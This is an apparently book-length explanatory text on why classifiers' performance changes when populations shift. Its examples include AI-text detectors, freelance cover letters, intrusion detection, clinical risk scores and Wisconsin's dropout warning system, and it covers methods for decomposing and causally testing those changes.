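| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
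| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

RoBERTa's false positive rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%, but the detector was already of no practical use because it flagged more than nine in ten human texts. MAGE's rate fell by more than half over the same period, so false positives did not rise generally.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Editing moved some detectors' rates up and others down, even though the author and content stayed the same. For every detector except RADAR, the rate for later unedited documents differed from the earlier rate in the same direction that editing moved it. The later documents therefore seem to have been more polished before editing. Editing also changed their scores less, which fits this explanation.

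The study cannot show who did the polishing. The editing company restricts its editors' use of AI, but customers could have used ChatGPT before they submitted their drafts, and the researchers did not check. If RoBERTa still wrongly flagged 92.7% of human texts and caught every AI-written one, a rate of 96.4% would mean that AI wrote about half of the later documents. That share seems high for the whole period, but it is not impossible, since GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' 2025 data. A change in the kinds of documents customers submitted could also have contributed. One of the three authors works for the editing company.

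Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts in their study from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The researchers call these flag rates, not false positive rates, because some recent authors probably used AI.

Their data allow a rough check. When they had AI polish the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. If every flag on a recent abstract was correct and the authors had used AI in a similar way, Pangram's figures imply that AI had polished 23% of recent abstracts (14.9 divided by 64.4), and GPTZero's imply 24% (8.9 divided by 37.6). The estimates are almost the same even though the detectors' sensitivities are very different, which favours AI use as the explanation. A drift in human style would have produced this agreement only if it had raised the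 two detectors' error rates in about the same ratio as their sensitivities. That could have happened, since both detectors respond to similar features.

Checking one detector against another does not solve the problem. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. They acknowledge that these flags may not be errors, because nobody has verified who wrote the articles. If a journalist's style led both detectors to mistake an article for AI writing, that article would not be among the 812.

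Older texts provide a reliable measure of a detector's errors, but only for older writing styles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examines 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Two detectors both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both detectors to flag a page would therefore reduce the false positive rate on those pages to 0.3%. The rate could be higher on current pages if people now write like AI in ways that mislead both detectors.

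Researchers can get a better sample of current human writing by watching people write. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues asked 99 people to write in an editor that recorded every change. Each participant wrote one text without AI and then others with its help. Repeating such sessions every year would show whether a detector's false positive rate was rising, although people may write differently when someone is watching.

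### When a text has two authors

In the recordings of people writing with AI, the AI could continue a text or revise a passage, and the writer could accept, reject or rewrite its suggestions. The text editor's records show where each word came from, but not whether the finished text should count as AI-written.

Under one definition that Dycke and colleagues discuss, a text counts as AI-written if the share of its words that come from AI reaches a threshold. Many studies do not specify this threshold. Suppose that, of 100 essays, 20 contain no AI writing, 50 are 40% AI and 30 are entirely AI. The base rate is 30% with a threshold of 50%, and 80% with a threshold of 30%. A detector that flags exactly the 80 essays containing some AI writing has a precision of 38% with the 50% threshold and 100% with the 30% threshold, although the essays and the flags are the same.

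Other definitions depend on the purpose of the classification. A university that allows AI to correct grammar but not to supply arguments would need to know what the student asked the AI to do, which may not be clear from the finished text. Under another definition, a passage counts as human if its phrases occur in a reference collection of human writing. If people adopt AI's phrases and the collection is updated, the same passage can change from AI-written to human.

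Several of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram has a higher threshold for labeling a text AI-assisted, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. Its published accuracy of 97% therefore applies only to texts that AI wrote entirely, which become a smaller part of the population as more people write with AI's help.

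### Cover letters that no longer identify good workers

Employers also classify people when they use cover letters to judge who would do a job well. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how AI affected these judgements on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contains a price and a short written proposal.

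The researchers had a language model score a large sample of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one addressed the specific job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer high-scoring proposals, because applicants who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those with higher scores were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

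In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes proposals at the click of a button. The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the period from late March 2024, and proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9. By then, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth only $14.85, and scores no longer predicted whether the person hired would earn five stars. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

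The rise in scores alone could have been covariate shift, but the same score also came to mean something different, which is concept shift. Before ChatGPT, proposals that scored 12 or more were the most likely to win the job. More than half of the proposals written with the tool reach that score, so an employer who still relied on that cutoff would shortlist many people who had made little effort. The evidence on job performance comes only from applicants whom employers hired, so the selective labels problem arises again and could hide part of the relation between scores and ability.

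Galdin and Silbert estimated the wider effect by modeling the pre-ChatGPT market and simulating hiring with proposals that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in the first months after the tool's launch. Only people with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in these members' letters with changes in everyone else's. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell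 which were which. Employers instead relied more on applicants' work history, which could make it harder for newcomers to find work.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how often people completed their jobs. Employers may have found adequate substitutes for the letters, or the effects may take longer to appear than the study's five months. An evaluator who looked only at completed jobs would have missed the change in what a good letter meant.

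### More attacks and more alerts

Intrusion detection systems monitor computer networks and raise an alert when activity looks like an attack. The base rate of attacks is usually very low. Suppose a system examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. If its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, it raises 9 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%.

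AI tools could raise the base rate of attacks by making them cheaper and easier to carry out. If the additional attacks look the same to a detector as the earlier ones, the change is label shift. With 50 attack events a day instead of ten, the system in the example raises 45 correct alerts a day, and its precision rises to 4.3%.

Legitimate activity may change too. If a company's staff start using AI agents that log in and search files at unusual speed, more harmless events could look like attacks. If this raises the false positive rate to 0.5%, the system will produce about 5,000 false alerts a day alongside the 45 correct ones, and its precision will return to 0.9%.

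## Dividing a change in performance into its parts

The intrusion detector's precision returned to its original level because an increase in attacks raised it and a change in harmless activity lowered it again. An evaluator who has features and outcomes from both periods can often calculate how much each change contributed. The simplest method is standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

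### Standardisation by hand

Suppose that a classifier sorts easy and hard cases, and that the model stays the same throughout.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Error rate, easy | Error rate, hard | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| After | 40% | 60% | 5% | 35% | 23% |

To isolate the effect of the mix, the evaluator calculates the overall error rate that the new mix would have produced with the old error rates, which is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The mix therefore explains 10 of the 13 points, and the higher error rate on hard cases explains the other 3. But the evaluator could equally well have changed the error rates first. The old mix with the new error rates gives 11%, so the higher error rate explains only 1 point and the mix explains 12.

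The two answers differ by 2 points because the changes interact. Hard cases' share of the population rose by 40 percentage points and the classifier's error rate on them rose by 5 points, which together add 2 points (0.4 × 5 = 2) that neither change would have produced alone.

Averaging the two orders gives 11 points for the mix and 2 for the error rate. This average is the Shapley value, from a 1953 method for dividing a group's gains among its members. It treats both changes alike and its parts always add up to the total, but it is a convention. For a practical decision, one of the original answers may be more useful. Restoring the old error rate on hard cases would now save 3 points, and restoring the old mix, perhaps by sending some hard cases to human reviewers, would save 12.

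The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the cases. Suppose half of the hard cases were originally fairly hard, with an error rate of 20%, and half were very hard, with an error rate of 40%. If the very hard cases now make up three-quarters of the group, its error rate rises from 30% to 35%, even though the classifier does as well as before on each kind. If the evaluator uses three groups instead of two, the change in mix accounts for all 13 points.

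If developers replaced the model between the two periods, the evaluator should first run both versions on the same cases. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much such a replacement can change performance on the original population, with separate terms for the new model and for covariate shift.

### The case-mix benchmark

The AUC compares pairs of cases, so an evaluator cannot standardise it by averaging over groups. For clinical models, *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed comparing the AUC with benchmark values instead. One benchmark, the model-based c-statistic, is the AUC the model would have among the new patients if its predicted probabilities were correct for them.

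To calculate the benchmark, the evaluator uses the model's predicted risk for each new patient to draw an artificial outcome in place of the real one. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the event in about 30% of the draws. The benchmark is the AUC for these artificial outcomes, and a stable figure requires at least 100 draws per patient. The gap between the original AUC and the benchmark comes from the case mix, and the gap between the benchmark and the AUC for the real outcomes comes from errors in the model's coefficients. The evaluator needs the model, its original AUC, and the new patients' features and outcomes, but not the original records.

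In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) tested the benchmark on simulated patients. The table gives typical results for their largest samples.

| New population | Original AUC | New AUC | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Patients vary more, and the predictor has a weaker effect | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
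| Patients vary less, and the predictor has the same effect | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the AUC is unchanged even though the model's coefficient is now too large. The patients vary more, which alone would have raised the AUC to 0.96, but the weaker effect cancelled the gain. In the third row, the AUC falls although the model is still correct.

The same study shows why a single test for any difference between the populations is a poor substitute. A permutation test, which shuffles patients between the old and new data, found a difference in at most 3% of the samples with the weaker effect, but in up to 39% of the samples in which only the mix had changed.

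Nieboer and colleagues also applied the benchmark to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the data its developers used, and 0.68 and 0.69 in two other studies. The benchmarks for those studies were 0.69 and 0.77. The first study's patients were more alike than the developers' patients, which explains most of the decline. The second study's patients were more varied, so the model should have done better than it did in the developers' data. Even after the researchers refitted it to the second study's patients, its AUC was only 0.73, which suggests that its three predictors were less informative for them.

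The actual AUC can differ from the benchmark even if the population has not changed. The coefficients may have been wrong from the start, for example because the developers had too few patients.

### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Evaluators often have to judge a model before the new outcomes are known. If only the mix of features has changed, importance weighting can estimate the new error rate from old outcomes. In the earlier example, the share of easy cases has halved and the share of hard cases has tripled, so each old easy case gets a weight of 0.5 and each old hard case gets a weight of 3. The weighted error rate is 20%, the same as in the first calculation above. The true rate is 23%, but the evaluator would discover the 3-point difference only when the new outcomes arrived.

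When there are many features, the evaluator trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1 and the case's weight is 3. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes a related method for measures such as the AUC.

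Weighting makes an estimate less certain, because a few old cases may have to represent much of the new population. A common approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 60% of the new population is hard and 200 of 1,000 old cases are hard, the weighted data are equivalent to about 500 unweighted cases. If only 20 of the old cases are hard, the equivalent number falls to about 55. If none are, weighting can't help, because the old data include no results on hard cases.

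### A division into three terms

Cai and colleagues deal with poor overlap by comparing outcomes only where old and new cases have features in common. They define a shared population, S, made up mostly of the kinds of case that are common in both periods. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the shares of old and new cases with features *x*, the share in S is proportional to

*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

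Let R<sub>old</sub>(*x*) be the model's average loss on old cases with features *x*, and R<sub>new</sub>(*x*) its average loss on new ones. Because the model is fixed, these can differ only if P(Y|X) has changed. With E for an average over the population in the subscript, the change in loss is the sum of three terms:

(E<sub>S</sub>[R<sub>old</sub>] − E<sub>old</sub>[R<sub>old</sub>]) + E<sub>S</sub>[R<sub>new</sub> − R<sub>old</sub>] + (E<sub>new</sub>[R<sub>new</sub>] − E<sub>S</sub>[R<sub>new</sub>])

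The first term is the effect of moving from the old mix to the shared one, with outcomes unchanged. The second is concept shift, measured on the shared mix. The third is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one, and it is large when the model does badly on kinds of cases that were rare or absent before.

In the example above, S is 64% easy and 36% hard. The error rate on S is 14% with the old error rates and 15.8% with the new ones. The three terms are 14 − 10 = 4 points, 15.8 − 14 = 1.8 points, and 23 − 15.8 = 7.2 points. The two terms for the mix add up to 11.2 points, close to the Shapley value of 11.

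In practice, the evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Measure the average loss on old and new cases, both with known outcomes.
2. Train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their features.
3. Weight each old case by its estimated chance of being new, and each new case by its chance of being old, with a correction if the samples differ in size.
4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each sample, and subtract.

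Cases that clearly belong to one period get little weight in step 4, so no single case can dominate the average as one can in ordinary importance weighting.

Cai and colleagues applied this to their employment model, whose accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 1 point or less. Concept shift, at 6.3 points, explained most of the decline. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the model. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features were not equally likely to have a job in the two states. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia data, had an accuracy of 70% in Maryland.

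The two terms for the mix can call for different remedies. When the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the error rate rose by about 17 points, nearly all of it in the third term. The training data had included no older people, and adding new data on them raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another test, the training data included people of all ages but too many young ones. The first term was larger in this test, at 2 points, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

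The method requires some overlap between the populations and enough new outcomes to measure the model's performance, but it doesn't require enough to train a new model. It also requires a performance measure that is an average over individual cases, such as accuracy or squared error, so it does not work for the F1 score.

### Following a causal graph

A division into mix and concept shift may be too coarse to act on. A hospital that learns its patients' features have changed still has to find out which ones matter. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the change among more parts using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

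For each variable in the graph, there is a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes. Age might have no causes in the graph, for example, while vital signs depend on age and death depends on both. The method then works like the calculation with two orders at the start of this section. It switches the mechanisms one at a time from their old state to their new one, and measures the change in the model's average loss at each step. A mechanism's contribution is its average effect over all possible orders:

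contribution of *d* = average of [loss with C and *d* changed − loss with only C changed]

where *d* is the mechanism and C is the set of mechanisms that come before it in a given order. With three mechanisms, there are six orders and eight combinations of old and new. Most of these combinations never occurred, so the method estimates the loss for each one by importance weighting. The number of combinations doubles with every added mechanism, and for large graphs the researchers rely on approximations.

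The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many of the older ones, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added more older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had thus detected the shortage of older patients that the researchers had created. Nobody knows the correct attribution for the rest of the gap, which came from real differences between the hospitals.

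The evaluator has to supply the graph, and a wrong graph can be misleading. In the first section's table of 10,000 cases, the classifier's overall error rate falls from 6% to 5.1% when the base rate falls from 20% to 2%. Suppose the flag is the only feature. If the evaluator assumes that class membership causes the flag, as influenza causes a cough, then only one mechanism has changed, and the lower base rate explains the whole fall of 0.9 points.

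If the evaluator reverses the arrow, the two mechanisms are the share of cases with a flag and the chance of membership given a flag or no flag, and both have changed. The Shapley calculation then attributes a fall of 6.8 points to the smaller number of flags and a rise of 5.9 points to concept shift. The parts still add up to −0.9, but the evaluator might look for the cause of a large concept shift when only the base rate changed.

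Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's requirement for a correct graph is hard to meet. The method also assumes that every variable in the graph has been measured, that the mechanisms can change independently, and that the old data include every kind of case found in the new data.

### Estimating a new base rate from the flags

If a class causes its features and only the base rate has changed, the evaluator can estimate the new base rate without any new outcomes. The classifier flags some members and some non-members, so

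flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving this for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and now flags 10% of cases. The base rate is (10 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5.9%, and the precision is 53%. With a sample of 1,000 cases, chance variation in the flag rate alone gives a range of about 3.7% to 8.1% for the base rate.

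When the class is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate has risen from 5% to 7% without the evaluator noticing, the true base rate is only 3.6%. The method also works only if the flag rate can change with the base rate. The veterans' hospitalization score in the first section always flagged the highest-scoring tenth, so its flag rate would have stayed at 10% however rare the outcome became. An evaluator would have to count the veterans above a fixed score instead.

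Most importantly, the answer depends on the assumption of label shift. Suppose that the base rate used to be 20%, so that 82% of flagged cases and 2.6% of unflagged ones were members. If those two percentages have stayed the same, which is covariate shift with the flag as the only feature, a flag rate of 10% implies a different base rate and precision:

| Assumption | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
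| Label shift | 5.9% | 53% |
| Covariate shift | 10.5% | 82% |

We cannot tell from the flags alone which row is right, but scores can sometimes rule out label shift. Suppose that a stricter threshold used to have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. If the base rate is now 5.9% and nothing else has changed, that threshold should flag 4.5% of cases. If it flags 7%, something else must have changed too. A rate of 4.5% would be consistent with label shift but would not prove it.

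Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) explain in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that some assumption is unavoidable, because the new features could look exactly like the old ones even if their outcomes were completely different, and no method that uses only the features could detect this. They propose a weaker assumption, that the base rate and a few features have shifted together. For example, more customers might cancel a service in some states and fewer in others, while customers with the same state and outcome are otherwise similar to earlier ones.

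Under this assumption, an evaluator can work out the new distribution without new outcomes, but only if the remaining features differ enough between the classes. On real datasets with natural shifts, this approach reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. It would still fail if most of the features had shifted.

### Changed behaviour or a broken pipeline

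All these methods assume that the recorded features are correct. In the music service from the first section, recorded activity could fall because subscribers listened less or because a database join had failed. Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score in both cases before anyone knew which subscribers had cancelled.

Importance weighting assumes that the subscribers have changed, so it gives more weight to old records with low activity. Optimal transport assumes that the subscribers are the same and only their records have changed. It pairs each new record with an old one so that the overall difference in features is as small as possible, and assumes that paired records have the same outcome. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 simulations, with the old F1 score for comparison.

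| What changed | Old F1 score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | **0.01** | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.05** |
| Both | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate only when the change is the kind it assumes. When behaviour changed and the join also failed, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

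Leest and colleagues therefore use information from the data pipeline, such as a log of which joins failed. They reproduce the fault in old records with known outcomes, for example by deleting the same features at the same rate. Then they weight those records to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and run the model on them. In tests on the music service with missing data, their estimates of F1 were off by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for the old score.

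The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help, by comparing the model's performance on the old records with and without the fault. In a simulated twelve-week period with five faults, one join failed for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have improved performance very little. The size of a change in the data was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

The researchers introduced these faults themselves and mostly assumed that the evaluator had identified them, which is easier than finding a fault in a real system. Their method still missed a sharp decline in week 8, which would have occurred without any of the faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who cancelled. The cause is unknown, but a change in P(Y|X) could have caused the decline, and reweighting old outcomes would not have reproduced it. Outcomes arrived only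 after 37 days, so the service would not have noticed the decline for more than a month.

### What a concept-shift term can mean

Concept shift is always relative to a set of features. When the data left out education, the relation between features and employment differed between West Virginia and Maryland, but much of that difference arose because the two states had different mixes of education levels. An evaluator who finds a large concept-shift term should therefore first check whether some unrecorded feature has become more or less common.

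The choice of features matters even when they all come from the same data. Cai and colleagues compared two models that identify land use from satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The terms describe changes in the features each model had learned to extract.

| Points of accuracy lost | Mix of features | Concept shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
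| Standard model | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Model trained to extract features that look alike in both periods | 1.7 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

The second model largely removed the change in the mix, as its designers intended, but the relation between its features and land use was no longer the same in the two periods. The images and their true classes were the same for both models.

If no missing feature explains the concept-shift term, it can still have several causes. In the hospital example, extra treatment for flagged patients halved the number who deteriorated. The tool's overall error rate rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, and since the patients' features stayed the same, the three-term and Shapley calculations all attribute the 2.5-point increase to concept shift. They would do the same if a new drug, unrelated to the tool, had helped the same patients, or if the hospital had narrowed its definition of deterioration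 and no longer counted half of these events. Gaming, such as the bank's applicants inflating their scores, also produces a concept-shift term.

Other records can narrow the possibilities. The hospital could apply its new definition to a sample of old cases and see whether the error rate changes. The bank could look for an unusual number of applicants just above its pass mark. But if the hospital introduced the tool and the drug in the same month and used both for the same patients, the data would look the same under either explanation. The hospital would have to withhold the tool's output from some patients at random to tell the two explanations apart.

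A large term for the mix does not rule out the classifier as a cause either. If doctors discharge patients with low scores, the remaining patients are sicker and harder to classify. The decomposition then attributes the higher error rate to the mix, even though using the classifier caused it. When decisions prevent outcomes from being observed, the calculation covers only the cases with known outcomes. For example, a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

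## Testing whether the classifier caused the change

To separate an alert tool's effect from that of a new drug introduced in the same month, a hospital needs a comparison group of similar patients who had the same access to the drug but whose care the tool did not affect.

Suppose that before the tool's launch, 50% of the patients it would have flagged deteriorated, and that a year after launch only 25% of flagged patients do. Suppose also that during that year the hospital hid the tool's output for some randomly chosen patients, and 40% of those it would have flagged deteriorated. Outside changes such as the drug account for 10 points of the 25-point drop, and the tool accounts for the other 15. Without the tool's effect on patients, its precision would be 40% rather than 25%.

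Evaluators can form the comparison group in several ways. The more control they have over who receives a prediction, the fewer assumptions they need.

### Predictions assigned by coin toss

The most direct test is to assign the predictions themselves at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, set out a procedure for yes-or-no predictions:

1. Choose the number of cases and a significance level, usually 5%.
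2. For each case, toss a fair coin to decide whether to predict the event, regardless of the case's features.
3. Give the prediction to whoever would normally act on it, and wait for the outcome.
4. Count how many cases in each group had the event.
5. Compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. If a difference this large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time, conclude that predictions affect outcomes.

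The test needs the coin because real predictions depend on the features. For example, it rains more often on days when forecasters predict rain, but the forecasts do not cause the rain. The test does not require a model, so an organisation can run it while still collecting training data.

If α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the number of cases needed in each group is

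N = χ² × [2(α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>) − (α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>)²] / [2(α<sub>0</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>)²]

where χ² is the test's critical value, 3.841 at the 5% level. For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives about 190 cases per group.

An experiment should have more than 190 cases per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula by setting the test statistic for the expected counts equal to the critical value, so with 190 cases per group, the expected counts of 95 and 76 events differ by just enough to be significant. Chance will make the actual difference smaller than that about half the time, and the test would then miss a real effect. The last column of the table gives the number of cases needed to meet the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

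| Outcome rates | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 29 | 58 |
| 50% and 40% | 190 | 390 |
| 50% and 48% | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,100 | 2,300 |

Small effects and rare outcomes quickly become expensive to study. If an organisation can afford only 1,000 cases per group and the rates are around 50%, it cannot detect differences below about 4.4 percentage points, even by the formula's lenient standard. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for the set of effects that cannot be reliably detected on a given budget. They suggest that deploying a model at all may be inappropriate if its likely effects fall in this region and larger experiments would be too costly or unethical, unless another method can detect those effects.

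They found no dataset designed for studying such effects, so they used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data showed an effect for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). In random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time.

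Opposite effects can cancel out, which is another reason a test that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. If a high-risk rating makes half of a bank's borrowers 10 percentage points more likely to default and the other half 10 points less likely, the overall default rate is the same with or without the rating, and the test misses both effects.

Coin-toss predictions also differ from a model's. Half of the healthiest patients would be rated high-risk, and doctors who noticed this might stop believing the ratings. The test can therefore show that predictions can change outcomes, but not how much a particular model has changed them.

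### Holding out some patients

A holdout measures the effect of a model as people use it. The hospital randomly chooses some patients and does not show their doctors the score. It should still calculate these patients' scores, so that it can compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the score with flagged patients whose doctors did not. In the hospital example, extra treatment lowers deterioration among flagged patients from 50% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, the hospital needs 58 flagged patients per group. The tool flags a tenth of patients, so each group needs about 580 patients in total. Without the hidden scores, the hospital would have to compare the overall deterioration rates of 6.8% and 4.3%, which would require about 1,300 patients per group.

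Even with random assignment, the tool can affect held-out patients. Doctors who see the score for most of their patients may learn what produces a high score and apply this to held-out patients, in which case the comparison understates the tool's effect. The comparison overstates the effect if flagged patients take up so much of the nurses' time that held-out patients receive less care than they would have without the tool.

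*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose the hold-out group. A simple random sample represents the population best. Holding out whole hospitals or regions would reduce the problem of doctors learning from the score, but a few regions may not be typical of a country. Volunteers probably differ from everyone else, and there may be too few of them.

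### How large a holdout should be

Holdouts can also supply retraining data that the model has not influenced. Scotland's SPARRA score faces the retraining problem described earlier. According to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, it estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year for about 80% of residents. Thoma notes that family doctors could already see version 3's scores, so version 4 might underestimate the risk for patients whom extra care had kept well.

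The proposed solution was to give each patient the higher of the two scores, which made calibration slightly worse. This is a cautious patch, because a patient whose risk has really fallen keeps the old score. Some of the same researchers have since studied holdouts as a more general solution in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025), but they calculated the holdout size for a different score. That score, ASPRE, estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors can lower the risk by prescribing aspirin.

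In a deliberately exaggerated example, women with certain features have a 60% risk without the score. After naive retraining, the score falsely reassures their doctors, and the risk rises to 70%.

A small holdout produces an inaccurate new score, while a large one leaves many women without any score. The total number of cases is

*k*<sub>1</sub>*n* + *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

where *N* is the population, *n* is the size of the holdout, *k*<sub>1</sub> is the case rate without a score, and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) is the rate with a score trained on *n* people. Suppose that *N* is 100,000, *k*<sub>1</sub> is 3%, and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) is 2% plus 2.5/*n*.

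| Holdout (invented figures) | Cases in the holdout | Cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 2,228 | 2,258 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 1,948 | 2,098 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 1,610 | 2,210 |

The best holdout size here is 5,000. It grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large would need a holdout only twice as large. For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that a holdout of about 10,000 would minimise the number of cases over time. These sizes are for holdouts used to train a model, so a holdout meant only to detect the score's effect could have a different size.

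### One site after another

When hiding individual scores is impractical, an organisation can introduce a classifier at one site after another, in random order. Each month, the evaluator compares sites that have it with sites that don't have it yet. A new drug or a change in the law doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally. A before-and-after comparison in one place, like the one for Project Maven in Somalia, can't separate the classifier's effect from the effects of other changes during the same period.

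The comparison is unreliable if managers start with the sites that are doing worst, or if sites still waiting for the classifier change their practices in anticipation. It also ends when the last site gets the classifier, so it may miss effects that take years to build up.

Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient there adds less information. A comparison on a single date therefore needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if outcomes were independent, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same hospital. With 100 flagged patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% then takes 12 hospitals per group instead of four.

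Some trials have randomised whole schools, though without staggered starts. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the US Department of Education began in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. Roughly half of the schools introduced an early-warning system to identify students at risk of dropping out. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absenteeism than the others, but there was no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A year was too short to see whether more students would graduate.

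### Students on either side of a cutoff

Perdomo and colleagues studied Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which was already in use statewide. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. For nearly all students, an estimate below about 75.5% meant a high-risk rating, one above about 81.5% meant low risk, and anything in between meant moderate risk.

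A student at 75.4% is practically the same as one at 75.6% but gets a different rating, so if graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the rating is probably the cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The researchers took students within one percentage point of each cutoff, fitted a straight line on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

| Change in rating | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
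|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, but the data are also compatible with no effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would need about four times as many students near the cutoff.

Students graduated more often than their scores implied. Non-White students with scores of about 60% had a graduation rate of 80%, and White students reached the same rate with scores of about 35%. Some of this gap may be a sign of success, if schools used the warnings to keep students from dropping out. But the estimated effect of a high-risk rating is about 5 points, and the top of the interval is 12, so most of the gap must have another cause unless the ratings helped students far below the cutoff much more than those near it.

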